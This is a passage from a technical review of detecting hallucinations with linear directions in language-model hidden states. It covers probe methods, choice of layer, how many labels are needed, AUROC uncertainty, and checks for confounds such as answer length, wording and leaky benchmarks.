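Partial least squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA) uses the labels to choose its directions. The first is the unit vector whose scores have the greatest covariance with the label. With two classes, this is always the direction of the difference of means. PLS-DA then subtracts from the hidden states whatever the first scores predict and repeats the search on the remainder. In a comparison by Lee and colleagues on TruthfulQA, five PLS-DA directions reached an AUROC of 0.926, while five SVD directions reached 0.795.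 SVD needed many more directions to reach a similar AUROC, averaging 0.929 over three datasets with 100 directions. PLS-DA also did better than logistic regression on the full hidden states with 200 or fewer labels.

### How much the difference of means captures

Lee and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of these methods. They used the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and three datasets of paired examples: TruthfulQA (4,135 examples) and two sets of dialogue responses, HaluEval-Dialogue (20,000) and FaithDial (5,848). For each of the nine combinations, they took the hidden state of the last token at the best layer, standardised it and measured AUROC by five-fold cross-validation, testing on each fifth of the examples a probe trained on the rest. These are the averages over the nine combinations:

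| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means alone | 0.834 |
| Difference of means and four further directions | 0.891 |
| PLS-DA, two directions | 0.910 |
| LDA with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| PLS-DA, five directions | 0.941 |
| Logistic regression with an L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression after removing the difference of means | 0.499 |

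Lee and colleagues conclude that the hallucination signal is mostly a shift in the average hidden state. The difference of means alone achieves 78% of the above-chance performance of unpenalized logistic regression, although it accounts for less than 3% of the total variance in the hidden states. Individual results ranged from 0.802 to 0.874.

"Dominates" overstates these results. An AUROC of 0.834 means that about 17% of pairs of one hallucinated and one correct example are ranked in the wrong order, compared with about 5% for logistic regression with a penalty, which is a large difference for a practical detector.

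LDA with shrinkage uses the same difference of means and adds only an estimate of the noise, yet it closes 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952. This suggests the other methods gain mostly by cancelling noise, as in the two-number examples. Since Lee and colleagues had already standardised the hidden states, correlations probably matter more here than unequal variances. The remaining gap may come from non-normal distributions or from how the penalty spreads the weights. A small neural network scored within 0.002 of penalised logistic regression in every combination, so curved boundaries didn't help on these data.

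Lee and colleagues tried a more complete correction for noise by whitening the hidden states, which removes all correlations and makes all variances equal. This lowered the AUROC of penalised logistic regression from 0.952 to 0.790. Whitening amplifies the directions in which the hidden states vary least, and in a limited sample these are mostly noise.

The drop to 0.499 is weak evidence of how well the difference of means works alone, because a result near chance was to be expected either way. Removing the difference of means makes the averages of the two classes equal, at least in the data used to compute it. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that if the averages are equal, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant prediction, for any convex loss, including the one logistic regression uses. In the first two-number example, the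 AUROC without the (2, 1) direction is exactly 0.5, although that direction alone reaches only 0.81 of a possible 0.94. The rest of the hidden state is uninformative by itself, but it helps to cancel noise.

The theorem doesn't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5 because, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, AUROC depends on rankings, not on average loss. Suppose all correct answers score 0, while hallucinated answers score 1 three times out of four and −3 otherwise. Both groups average 0, but the AUROC is 0.75. The measured 0.499 therefore shows that the hidden states had no strong asymmetry of this kind.

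These numbers come from models reading supplied texts, and they may not hold for answers a model writes itself. In the pilot on such answers, the paired direction did no better than chance. Probes trained on a model's own answers also tend to have lower AUROCs. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on answers to five sets of questions, and the average AUROC was 0.73 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.85 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough. The way the data was split into folds may also have raised the scores in the paired experiments. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the 4,135 examples include about five answers per question. Unless Lee and colleagues kept all the answers to a question in the same fold, nearly every test answer had others to the same question in the training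 data.

Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found little advantage in logistic regression. Trained on the same 200 hidden states (50 questions with four answers each), it came within 2.1 percentage points of the difference of means in every test. So few examples are unlikely to be enough to learn the correlations that gave logistic regression its advantage in Lee and colleagues' tests. The task was also easier, because noise that shifts the scores of all four answers to a question equally does not affect which one is chosen. The difference of means is therefore a sensible start with a few dozen labelled questions, and penalised logistic regression becomes more attractive as the set grows.

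### Choosing a layer

Each layer needs its own direction. The best layer is usually past the first third of the model and before the end. Lee and colleagues found it at layers 12 to 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 14 to 16 of 32 in Mistral-7B and 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested compressed, instruction-tuned models from the same three families and found that the best layers were 13 to 18 for Llama and Mistral and 19 to 25 for Qwen.

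Armstrong and colleagues put the best layer at 56% to 70% of the model's depth and call this range universal. But they tested only layers from about 60% to 90%, and for Llama-3.2-1B the shallowest layer they tested was the best, so an earlier one might have done better. In larger models the best layer can be much later. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports a median best layer of 19 out of 28 for Qwen3 0.6B, but 53 or 57 out of 64 for Qwen3 32B, depending on the token. The best layer also varied with the task, from about 60% of the depth on trivia questions to more than 80% on medical ones.

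A common explanation for weaker detection in the last layers is that they prepare the next token and drop information not needed for it. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the lost information includes the model's uncertainty. Better detection in the middle layers is consistent with this but is not direct evidence for it.

Without labelled data to spare for choosing a layer, the middle one is a reasonable default. Lee and colleagues compared several rules, again averaging over three models and three datasets:

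| Layer used for penalised logistic regression | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One quarter of the way through | 0.910 |
| Middle | 0.941 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.934 |
| Last | 0.918 |
| Average of the predictions from all layers | 0.944 |
| Best single layer | 0.952 |

With more labels, we can instead choose the layer with the highest average AUROC in cross-validation, again keeping all answers to a question in the same fold. In a small set, small differences between layers are weak evidence that one is better. With 50 examples of each class, an AUROC near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.02, twice the gap between the middle layer and the best one. Comparing layers on the same examples reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

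Bhatnagar and colleagues used the best layer for each dataset in their main comparison, but kept to layer 19 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct when they tested transfer to other datasets. Choosing the layer on the new dataset would have used labels that we assume we don't have in a transfer test.

Wang and colleagues propose a rule for choosing the layer without labels. At each layer, they estimate the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states, roughly the number of independent ways they vary, from the distances between each hidden state and its two nearest neighbours. This estimate often peaks in the middle layers and again near the end. The rule chooses the layer at the first peak, ignoring any peak after which the estimate soon rises again. On question answering, the rule did about as well as choosing the layer whose probe had the lowest validation loss (0.725 for both with Llama, and 0.853 against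 0.846 with Mistral). Its advantage was clearer on summaries (0.608 against 0.591 with Llama, and 0.771 against 0.712 with Mistral). Fitting the probe still requires labels.

A carefully chosen layer can still fail if the calibration set is too uniform. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for the negated statements in early layers, at right angles to it somewhat later, and aligned with it later still. A calibration set without negated statements could give a high AUROC at all these depths, although only the later layers have a direction that works for both kinds of statement. If the detector has to handle varied text, the examples used to choose the layer should vary in the same way.

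### Combining neighbouring layers

Layers close to the best one usually work almost as well. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, layer 18 was best, but each of layers 17 to 21 had an AUROC above 0.93. Lee and colleagues use this in a method they call LayerMix:

1. At every layer, fit a logistic regression with C = 0.001 and measure its AUROC by five-fold cross-validation within the training data.
2. Keep the five layers with the highest average AUROC. In practice they tend to be neighbours.
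3. Refit a separate logistic regression at each of the five layers on all the training data.
4. For a new answer, average the five predicted probabilities.

LayerMix reached an average AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.952 for the best single layer and 0.941 for the middle one. The gain of 0.002 over the best layer was statistically significant in six of the nine combinations, but it is too small to matter much in practice. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and say the main benefit is not having to know the best layer in advance. The number of layers hardly mattered, with three to ten layers giving between 0.952 and 0.954. Ranking layers by how many standard deviations separated the classes along the difference of means gave a lower AUROC, 0.943, because it selected scattered layers.

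The extra computation is modest, because a model produces the hidden states of all its layers in a single pass. Scoring and fitting took about 35 seconds for 5,000 examples. However, LayerMix produces five directions in five different layers, so there is no single vector to compare with a direction from another dataset or to use for steering. One direction at one well-chosen layer is more convenient for those purposes, and on these data it is almost as accurate.

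## How many labelled examples are needed

Researchers sometimes estimate a direction of 4,096 numbers from fifty labelled answers. This can work because each number needs to be only roughly right. When the dot product with a hidden state adds up the contributions from each number, the errors partly cancel, while the real difference between the classes accumulates. Whether fifty answers are enough depends on how far apart the classes are and how many dimensions contain noise.

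### The effect of sample size

Suppose the hidden states in each class vary around their average with a variance of 1 in each of D independent dimensions, and the two averages are a distance s apart. With n examples per class, each number in an estimated average has an error variance of 1/n, so each number in the difference of means has an error variance of 2/n. Over D dimensions, the squared length of the error is about 2D/n, while the squared length of the true difference is s². The error points in a random direction, which in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the true difference. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the estimate is then about s² + 2D/n, and the squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is

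cos² ≈ s² / (s² + 2D/n).

The classes are s·cos apart along the estimated direction. If the noise is normal, the AUROC is therefore about Φ(s·cos/√2), with Φ as in the formula for noisy directions above. The table shows the results for s = 1.5.

| Examples per class | Cosine, D = 200 | AUROC, D = 20 | AUROC, D = 200 | AUROC, D = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
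| 200 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

With D = 20, the AUROC levels off at 0.85 by 200 examples per class and stays there at 500. With D = 200, fifty examples per class give a direction about 62 degrees from the true one, but its AUROC is still well above chance. Only the ratio of D to n matters, so ten times as many noisy dimensions require ten times as many examples. The squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions reaches one half at n = 2D/s², which is 178 per class for s = 1.5 and D = 200.

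These values are realistic for paired texts. Lee and colleagues measured an average separation of 1.52 standard deviations along the difference of means. They also found a cosine of 0.85 between directions from two halves of TruthfulQA, which we can use to estimate D. Two such estimates contain the same true difference but have independent errors, so the expected cosine between them is s²/(s² + 2D/n), the square of each one's cosine with the true direction. If the classes were of similar size, each half had about 1,000 examples per class, which gives D ≈ 200. D may be lower, because the halves covered different categories of question and their true directions may have differed a little. For the whole dataset, the AUROC formula then predicts about 0.85, slightly above the measured 0.815 to 0.824. The gap may arise because the scores were not normally distributed.

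### When a small set fails

The number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the square of the separation, s. If s is 0.75 instead of 1.5, the best possible AUROC falls to 0.70, and the squared cosine doesn't reach one half until there are 711 examples per class. With 50 per class, the AUROC would be 0.55. This is a serious concern for a model's own answers, where the classes tend to be closer together than in paired texts. Labelling mistakes also reduce the separation. Random errors in 10% of the labels reduce it by 20%, which raises the number of examples needed by about 56%.

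Real hidden states have more noise in some dimensions than in others. Sorscher and colleagues developed a theory of learning from few examples that allows for this, and *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* applies it to brain recordings. In their formula, most noise terms shrink as the number of examples grows, but noise along the line between the class averages does not shrink to zero. More labels improve the estimate of that line, but individual answers still vary along it.

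The formula also assumes independent examples. Five answers to one question share a topic and often a mistake, so they add less information than answers to five different questions. In *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models*, Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues (2012) found a similar problem when classifying about 2,550 light spectra of single blood and tumour cells from only a few donors and cell cultures. Their classifier recognised 89% of the leukaemia cells when they split the data by spectrum, but 30% when they split it by donor and culture, not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five cell types. For a hallucination direction, the number of distinct questions is usually a safer measure of sample size than the number of answers.

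### How pairing reduces the number

Pairing a correct and a hallucinated answer to the same question cancels the noise they share, such as the effect of the question's topic. If the shared part is a fraction ρ of the variance, 2D/n in the formula becomes 2(1 − ρ)D/n. If ρ is 0.8, fifty pairs give as good a direction as 250 unpaired examples per class, with a cosine of 0.76 and an AUROC of 0.79. The best possible AUROC is still 0.86, because each new answer is scored without a pair and none of its noise cancels.

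*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers the extreme case in which every pair differs by the same vector. One pair would then be enough for a difference of means. Another common method, which takes the direction along which the paired differences vary most, would fail because the differences don't vary.

Real pairs are less tidy, but a hundred can be enough to give a stable direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares directions computed from small sets of pairs with a reference direction computed from 500. For most datasets, the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. The datasets covered behaviours that researchers try to steer, not hallucinations. The smaller sets also came from the same 500 pairs, which raises the cosine. Even if the differences within pairs were pure noise, the direction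 from 100 of the 500 pairs would have a cosine of √(100/500) ≈ 0.45 with the reference. Correcting for this overlap lowers a cosine of 0.90 to about 0.87, which still indicates a stable direction.

### How simpler models reduce the number

Fitting fewer unknowns also reduces the number of labels needed. Suppose 20 of the 200 noisy dimensions contain 80% of the squared separation, and we know which ones they are. With 50 examples per class, using only those 20 raises the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.79. With 500 per class, both approaches give 0.82. With unlimited data, the restricted direction reaches only 0.83, compared with 0.86 for the full one, because it leaves out the signal in the other 180 dimensions.

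Lee and colleagues found the same kind of crossover. They compared logistic regression on the full hidden states with PLS-DA restricted to three directions, averaging over six combinations of model and dataset. PLS-DA did better with up to 200 labelled examples, and full logistic regression did better with 500 or more. The example above assumed the directions were already known, whereas PLS-DA has to learn them from the same labels, but using only three still makes it much less likely to fit noise. An L2 penalty has a similar effect without strictly limiting the number of directions. These results come from paired texts, and the crossover may come at a different number of examples for a model's own answers.

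*PARALLAX* (2026) reports learning curves for Llama-3.3-70B on TruthfulQA, with 25 to 500 labels and ten random samples at each size. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and a probe based on differences between layers came close to their best performance with 250 labels. With fewer than 500 labels, a method based on SVD did not reliably beat guessing. Its AUROC was only 0.545 even with all the labels, so this result is weak evidence of how many labels a good low-rank method needs.

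The dataset mattered at least as much as the method, so no single number of labels suits every task. On HaluBench, which contains answers to questions about supplied texts, the best single method in *PARALLAX* had already plateaued at 20 labels. On RAGTruth, which also tests whether answers agree with supplied documents, results were unstable even with 400 labels, and no method in that comparison exceeded an AUROC of 0.57. For a vision-language model, *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.936 with 50 labelled tokens per class.

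### Thirty-two labels and many unlabelled answers

Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, reduced the number of fitting labels to 32 with a method called the Truthfulness Separator Vector. Instead of looking for a direction in the existing hidden states, it changes the hidden states so that the classes are easier to separate:

1. After the model has answered, add a vector v to the hidden states of every token at one fairly early layer. Run the remaining layers and take the last token's final hidden state, scaled to length 1.
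2. Keep one reference point for truthful answers and one for hallucinated answers. The closer an answer is to a reference point, the higher its probability of belonging to that class.
3. Adjust v to raise the probability of the correct label for the 32 labelled answers. The reference points move gradually towards the averages of their classes.
4. Use the result to assign provisional labels, called pseudo-labels, to unlabelled answers from the same model. Add the 128 most confident ones to the training set and continue training.

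Park and colleagues assign pseudo-labels to the unlabelled answers using optimal transport, a method for matching two sets with the smallest total mismatch. The pseudo-labels must agree with the classifier's probabilities as far as possible, while keeping the share of hallucinations the same as among the labelled examples. If each answer were simply given its more probable class, an early classifier that leaned towards "truthful" might label almost every answer that way and then train on its own mistake. The algorithm first raises each probability to the 20th power, which pushes most answers clearly towards one class. It then alternately rescales the numbers so that each answer's two probabilities add up to 1 and the classes have the required shares. The confident answers are those whose pseudo-label agrees most closely with the classifier's original probability.

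The table gives AUROCs for LLaMA-3.1-8B. In the last column, every answer in the training set had a true label.

| Dataset | Labels for fitting | Labelled answers only | With pseudo-labels | Fully labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 32 | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| TriviaQA | 64 | 0.808 | 0.840 | 0.872 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 64 | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.886 |
| NQ Open (search queries) | 64 | 0.712 | 0.761 | 0.780 |

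The pseudo-labels raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.05, and about 95% of the 128 chosen for TruthfulQA were correct. When Park and colleagues deliberately flipped labels until 25% were wrong, the AUROC fell only to 0.813, about the same as without pseudo-labels. Eight labelled answers were too few for good results.

These results do not show that 32 labels are enough for an ordinary difference of means. Without v, the reference points had an AUROC of 0.522 on TruthfulQA. That figure probably understates how well simple directions work, because the reference points started at random positions and kept 99% of their old value at each update. With 32 examples and a batch size of 128, twenty rounds of training make only twenty updates, which would leave the points closer to where they started than to the class averages.

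The figure of 32 also leaves out most of the labels in the experiment. Park and colleagues used another 100 labelled question-answer pairs to choose the layer and other settings, and a quarter of the 817 TruthfulQA questions for testing, which brings the total to about 336 labels. They labelled the answers automatically by measuring similarity to reference answers. This took little effort, but someone labelling by hand would have to label all of them. The choice of labeller also affected the results. When GPT-4o judged the answers instead, the AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.751.

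### Very few hallucinations, many correct answers

A reliable model may produce thousands of correct answers and only a few hallucinations. With unequal classes, the noise term 2D/n in the formula becomes

D(1/n_H + 1/n_C),

where n_H and n_C are the numbers of hallucinated and correct examples. Ten hallucinations and ten correct answers give 0.2D. Adding an unlimited number of correct answers reduces this to 0.1D, the same as having twenty of each. Extra correct answers therefore help, but never by more than doubling the size of a balanced set would. For s = 1.5 and D = 200, they raise the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.63.

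Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested this situation on two other tasks. They recognised spam emails from the hidden states of Gemma-2-9b, with 1,750 ordinary emails as negative examples, and detected dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with 340 honest ones. They used 1 to 150 positive examples, repeated each experiment with ten random samples, and compared the results with training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

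With one to ten positive examples, the additional negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty, close to what the formula predicts. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. These are smaller than the formula predicts, but an easy task may already be near its best possible AUROC with that many positives.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also used GPT-4o mini to write more spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the AUROC by 0.026, roughly as much as doubling the real examples. Ten or twenty times as many made the results worse, probably because the probes learned the style of the generated emails.

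Calling hallucination detection "reliable" overstates this evidence. Spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the model itself classified correctly. The dishonesty task likewise used questions to which the model knew the answer, so neither task included errors from missing knowledge. A more modest practical lesson is that when hallucinations are scarce, there is no need to discard correct answers to balance the classes, as long as the fitting method weights the classes equally.

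### Labels for choosing and testing

Fitting a direction often needs fewer labels than choosing a layer, setting a cut-off or testing the result. It isn't safe to use the same labelled answers for all four steps.

Choosing the best-scoring of many layers tends to favour one that scored well by chance. Suppose that 32 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.70 and that we compare them on 25 correct and 25 hallucinated answers. If their errors were independent, the best layer would score about 0.85 on average. Real layers make similar errors on the same answers, so the effect is smaller, but the best layer's score is still too high. Lee and colleagues checked for this by choosing layers only within the training part of each split, and their AUROCs changed by at most 0.010. They had thousands of examples, so we can't infer much from their check about a set of fifty.

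Choosing a cut-off score for warnings can take more labelled examples than finding the direction. If at most 5% of correct answers should trigger a warning and the cut-off is set using fifty correct answers, it falls among the two or three highest scores. The actual false alarm rate then has a standard error of about three percentage points, more than half the 5% target. A 1% limit requires several hundred correct answers.

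For testing, Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give the standard error of an AUROC of A:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n_H − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_C − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_H n_C).

Q₁ is the chance that two random hallucinated answers both score higher than one random correct answer. Q₂ is the chance that one random hallucinated answer scores higher than two random correct ones. They are approximately Q₁ ≈ A/(2 − A) and Q₂ ≈ 2A²/(1 + A).

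For A = 0.80, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. With 25 test answers in each class,

SE² = [0.16 + 24 × 0.027 + 24 × 0.071] / 625 ≈ 0.0040,

so the standard error is 0.063. The 95% interval is 1.96 times this on either side, or about 0.12, and runs from 0.68 to 0.92. A test this small can't distinguish a mediocre detector from an excellent one. With 100 answers in each class the margin is 0.06, and with 400 it is 0.03. Extra correct answers help less than one might hope. With 25 hallucinated and 1,000 correct answers, the margin is still 0.10.

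Beleites and colleagues similarly concluded from their cell data that a good but imperfect classifier needs 75 to 100 test samples, and that showing one classifier is better than another often takes hundreds. Park and colleagues' TruthfulQA result varied by only 0.002 between random seeds. But about 204 test questions give a standard error of nearly 0.03 if half the answers are hallucinated, so the difference between 0.842 and 0.855 is well within the uncertainty.

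Cross-validation makes better use of a small set because every answer is used once for testing. With fifty answers per class, the margin of error at an AUROC of 0.80 is about 0.09. The layer and penalty must be chosen separately within each training part, using a second round of cross-validation.

### Drawing a learning curve

The most direct way to find out whether there are enough labels is to see what happens with fewer. *Sample size determination via learning-type curves* (2023) describes the general procedure, which draws many random samples of each size and scores them all on the same test data. For a hallucination direction, it could work as follows:

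1. Set aside a fixed test set of questions, ideally with at least 100 correct and 100 hallucinated answers.
2. Choose sizes that double, such as 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 examples per class.
3. At each size, draw at least 20 random samples of questions from the calibration set. For each sample, repeat the whole fitting procedure, including the choice of layer and penalty, and measure the AUROC on the test set. This is fast because the hidden states have to be computed only once.
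4. Plot the average AUROC at each size, together with the range that contains the middle 80% of the results. The lower end matters because a real project has only one calibration set, which may be an unlucky one.
5. Stop labelling when the last doubling raised the average by less than an amount fixed in advance, such as 0.01, and the range is narrow enough for the intended use. If the curve is still rising, label more questions.

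The range at the largest sizes will look too narrow, because samples that contain most of the calibration set are nearly identical. The range also leaves out the test set's error, which shifts the whole curve up or down, so the curve's shape is more reliable than its height. A flat curve can simply mean that the method has reached a low ceiling, which may be why Armstrong and colleagues saw no gain beyond fifty questions.

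A second check, which needs no test labels, is to split the calibration questions at random, compute a direction from each half, and measure the cosine r between the two directions. Under the assumptions of the formula above, the direction from the full set has a cosine of about √(2r/(1 + r)) with the direction that unlimited data would give. If r is 0.25, the second cosine is 0.63, and more labels should help considerably. If r is 0.9, it is 0.97, and more labels of the same kind will hardly change the direction. The check can't detect a fault that both halves share, such as hallucinated answers being longer throughout the calibration set.

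## Checking what the direction measures

A high AUROC shows that hallucinated and correct examples differ along a direction, but not that the direction measures hallucination. If the hallucinated answers in a dataset are longer, use different words or come from harder questions, a direction can separate the classes by any of these features. Adding labels from the same source doesn't help, because the new examples differ in the same ways. Some checks need only the examples and hidden states already collected. Others alter the model while it runs to test whether the direction affects its answers.

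### Shuffled labels

The easiest check is to shuffle the labels across the whole dataset and repeat the procedure, including the choice of layer and penalty. The AUROC on the test answers should then be close to 0.5. Lee and colleagues got 0.500 ± 0.003. A clearly higher value suggests a mistake, such as using the test answers to choose the layer.

With 25 test answers per class, the AUROC under shuffled labels has a standard error of about 0.08, so a single shuffle that reaches 0.6 doesn't indicate a problem. Repeating the shuffle also gives a p-value for the real result. If k of m shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, p is (k + 1)/(m + 1). *PARALLAX* uses 30 shuffles, so p cannot fall below 1/31, or about 0.03, which is weak evidence in a study of 22 methods and six datasets. For a simple probe, a thousand shuffles would take little compute, because the hidden states don't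 need to be recomputed.

Passing the shuffled-label check proves little, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else. A direction that actually detects length will also drop to 0.5. The check can even miss questions shared between the test and calibration sets. Near-identical answers help a probe only because they normally have the same label, and shuffling removes that match.

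### Length and wording

To test whether a direction measures answer length, we can score each answer by its word count. Lee and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.546 on TruthfulQA, 0.610 on HaluEval-Dialogue and 0.511 on FaithDial this way, far below their probes' AUROCs of about 0.95. Correcting for length statistically changed the probes' AUROCs by at most 0.003, so length explains almost none of their result.

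Wording might also explain some of the probe's AUROC. In HaluEval, for example, ChatGPT generated the hallucinated answers, which may share phrases that a direction could pick up. A suitable baseline is a logistic regression on word counts, fitted to the same calibration answers and tested on the same test answers. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's AUROC is no evidence that the direction measures anything beyond wording. If the probe does clearly better, word choice alone can't explain the result, but sentence structure or other features of style still might, because word counts ignore them.

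When the labelled examples are a model's own answers, the question alone can help predict whether an answer is correct. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the share of correct answers ranged from 19.5% in one category of questions to 62.2% in another, so the category is a fair predictor of correctness. A hidden-state probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline built from the prompt, but 2.5 points less accurate on obscure questions. Results varied by three to six points between folds, so neither difference is strong evidence that one method is more accurate than the other.

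The paper suggests this is because a model has to compute whether to refuse a question, so its hidden states must contain that decision somewhere. A model can produce an answer without computing whether the answer is true.

### Benchmarks that give the answer away

*PARALLAX* (May 2026) reports that in four of its six datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions), the prompt contained both the correct and the hallucinated answer, labelled as such. A method can therefore score well by detecting the labels. A difference of means over pairs reached an AUROC of 1.00 on HaluEval and MedHallu, but 0.44 on the legal questions. Another probe scored 0.96 on HaluEval in this format and 0.62 when the model answered the questions freely.

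The flaw is in the prompt, so a study that shows the model one answer at a time avoids it. Such a study may still have the problem with wording.

*PARALLAX* measures how much the text reveals by comparing the wording of the hallucinated answer with that of the reference answer. This similarity score reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval without any hidden states. It is an odd baseline, though, because it needs the reference answer, which no detector would have in use. The published formula also gives only one number per pair, which cannot rank one answer in the pair above the other, so the AUROCs must come from some variant of it. A classifier trained on the answer texts alone would be a cleaner test.

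These are some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Method | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 0.69 | 0.77 | not applicable |
| Linear probe at one layer | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Linear probe on differences between layers | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Probe on variance across ten sampled answers | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Average log-probability of the answer | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

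*PARALLAX* concludes that only the two linear probes hold up consistently. The single-layer probe is a logistic regression version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, so one of the oldest and simplest methods did as well as any newer one. Over 12 models, it averaged 0.706 on TruthfulQA and 0.879 on HaluBench. With Llama-3.3-70B, it beat text similarity by 0.06 on TruthfulQA and 0.14 on HaluBench, which are much smaller margins than those over 0.5.

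Some of the paper's numbers don't fit its conclusions. It requires a margin of more than 0.05 over text similarity, but the probe on differences between layers has a margin of only 0.04 on TruthfulQA. The text says every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the results include the 0.78 in the table and a 0.39 for another method. If the 0.78 is right, RAGTruth is not the unsolved benchmark that the paper describes. RAGTruth's human labels also belong to answers collected in advance, so Llama-3.3-70B was probably reading other models' text, and the low scores may not apply to answers that a model writes itself.

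### The model's own output probabilities

A model's output probabilities already contain some information about whether an answer is right. If a direction only duplicates it, there is little reason to extract hidden states. To check, we can fit a logistic regression on output measures alone, fit another that also includes the direction's score, and compare their AUROCs on the same test answers. With a single output measure c and a direction score s, the larger model is

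log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·c + d·s,

where p is the probability of a hallucination and a, b and d are fitted numbers.

A direction that does well alone can add very little. Suppose its score has a correlation of 0.5 with the label, the model's uncertainty has a correlation of 0.6 with the label, and the two have a correlation of 0.7 with each other. The correlation between score and label that remains after controlling for uncertainty is

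(0.5 − 0.6 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.7²)) ≈ 0.14.

Real probes show a similar loss. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the probe signal on average across 14 models. How much remained depended on the model's architecture and training, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measures how much hidden states add to a set of output measures, using one Qwen and one Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On a task where an answer counted as correct if the identifier it gave existed in a knowledge base, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004.

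Hidden states alone did better on the identifier task than on the multiple-choice questions, but the identifier alone already gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen, which left almost no room for improvement. All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero, but only Llama's on multiple choice was reliably above 0.02, the paper's stricter threshold. A developer therefore can't judge whether hidden states are worth using from their standalone AUROC, however high it is.

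The probe's advantage also depends on which output measure it is compared with. In the tests by Lee and colleagues on HaluEval-Dialogue, the probe had an AUROC of 0.961. The text's perplexity had an AUROC of 0.445, more than 0.5 lower. Asking the model whether the response was true and using the probability of its reply gave 0.812, about 0.15 lower than the probe.

If a direction passes this check, the hidden states contain information that the chosen output measures miss, but that information need not be about truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* reports that standard detectors fail on errors that draw on real knowledge of the subject. It is therefore worth calculating the AUROC separately for questions the model sometimes answers correctly and questions it never does. A direction that works only on the second group mostly detects missing knowledge.

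### How a baseline reversed a conclusion

Two versions of one paper give the clearest example of how much the output baseline matters. In the first, *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They chose answers using the correct-minus-wrong direction, fitted to fifty labelled questions.

Their baseline, cloze scoring, puts each candidate after the question without showing the others and picks the one whose tokens the model gives the highest average probability. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the direction raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy from 48% to 80% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 46% to 59%. The gains were larger on TruthfulQA, where Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 28.7% to 80.4%. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the models' hidden states contained far more information about the right answer than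 their outputs reflected.

Cloze scoring is a poor measure of which questions a model can answer. A correct answer in unusual words can score lower than a wrong one in common words. The prompt also leaves out the alternatives, so the model can't compare them. The usual way to ask a multiple-choice question is to list the options with letters and check which letter the model gives the highest probability.

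The October 2026 version, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, adds this baseline and covers 12 models. The direction still beat cloze scoring in 34 of 36 comparisons on knowledge benchmarks, but it was less accurate than the best lettered output in all 36. On these benchmarks, the large gains in the first version came mostly from a weak baseline. Someone who has the candidate answers can list them and ask the model for a letter, which requires no labels and no access to hidden states.

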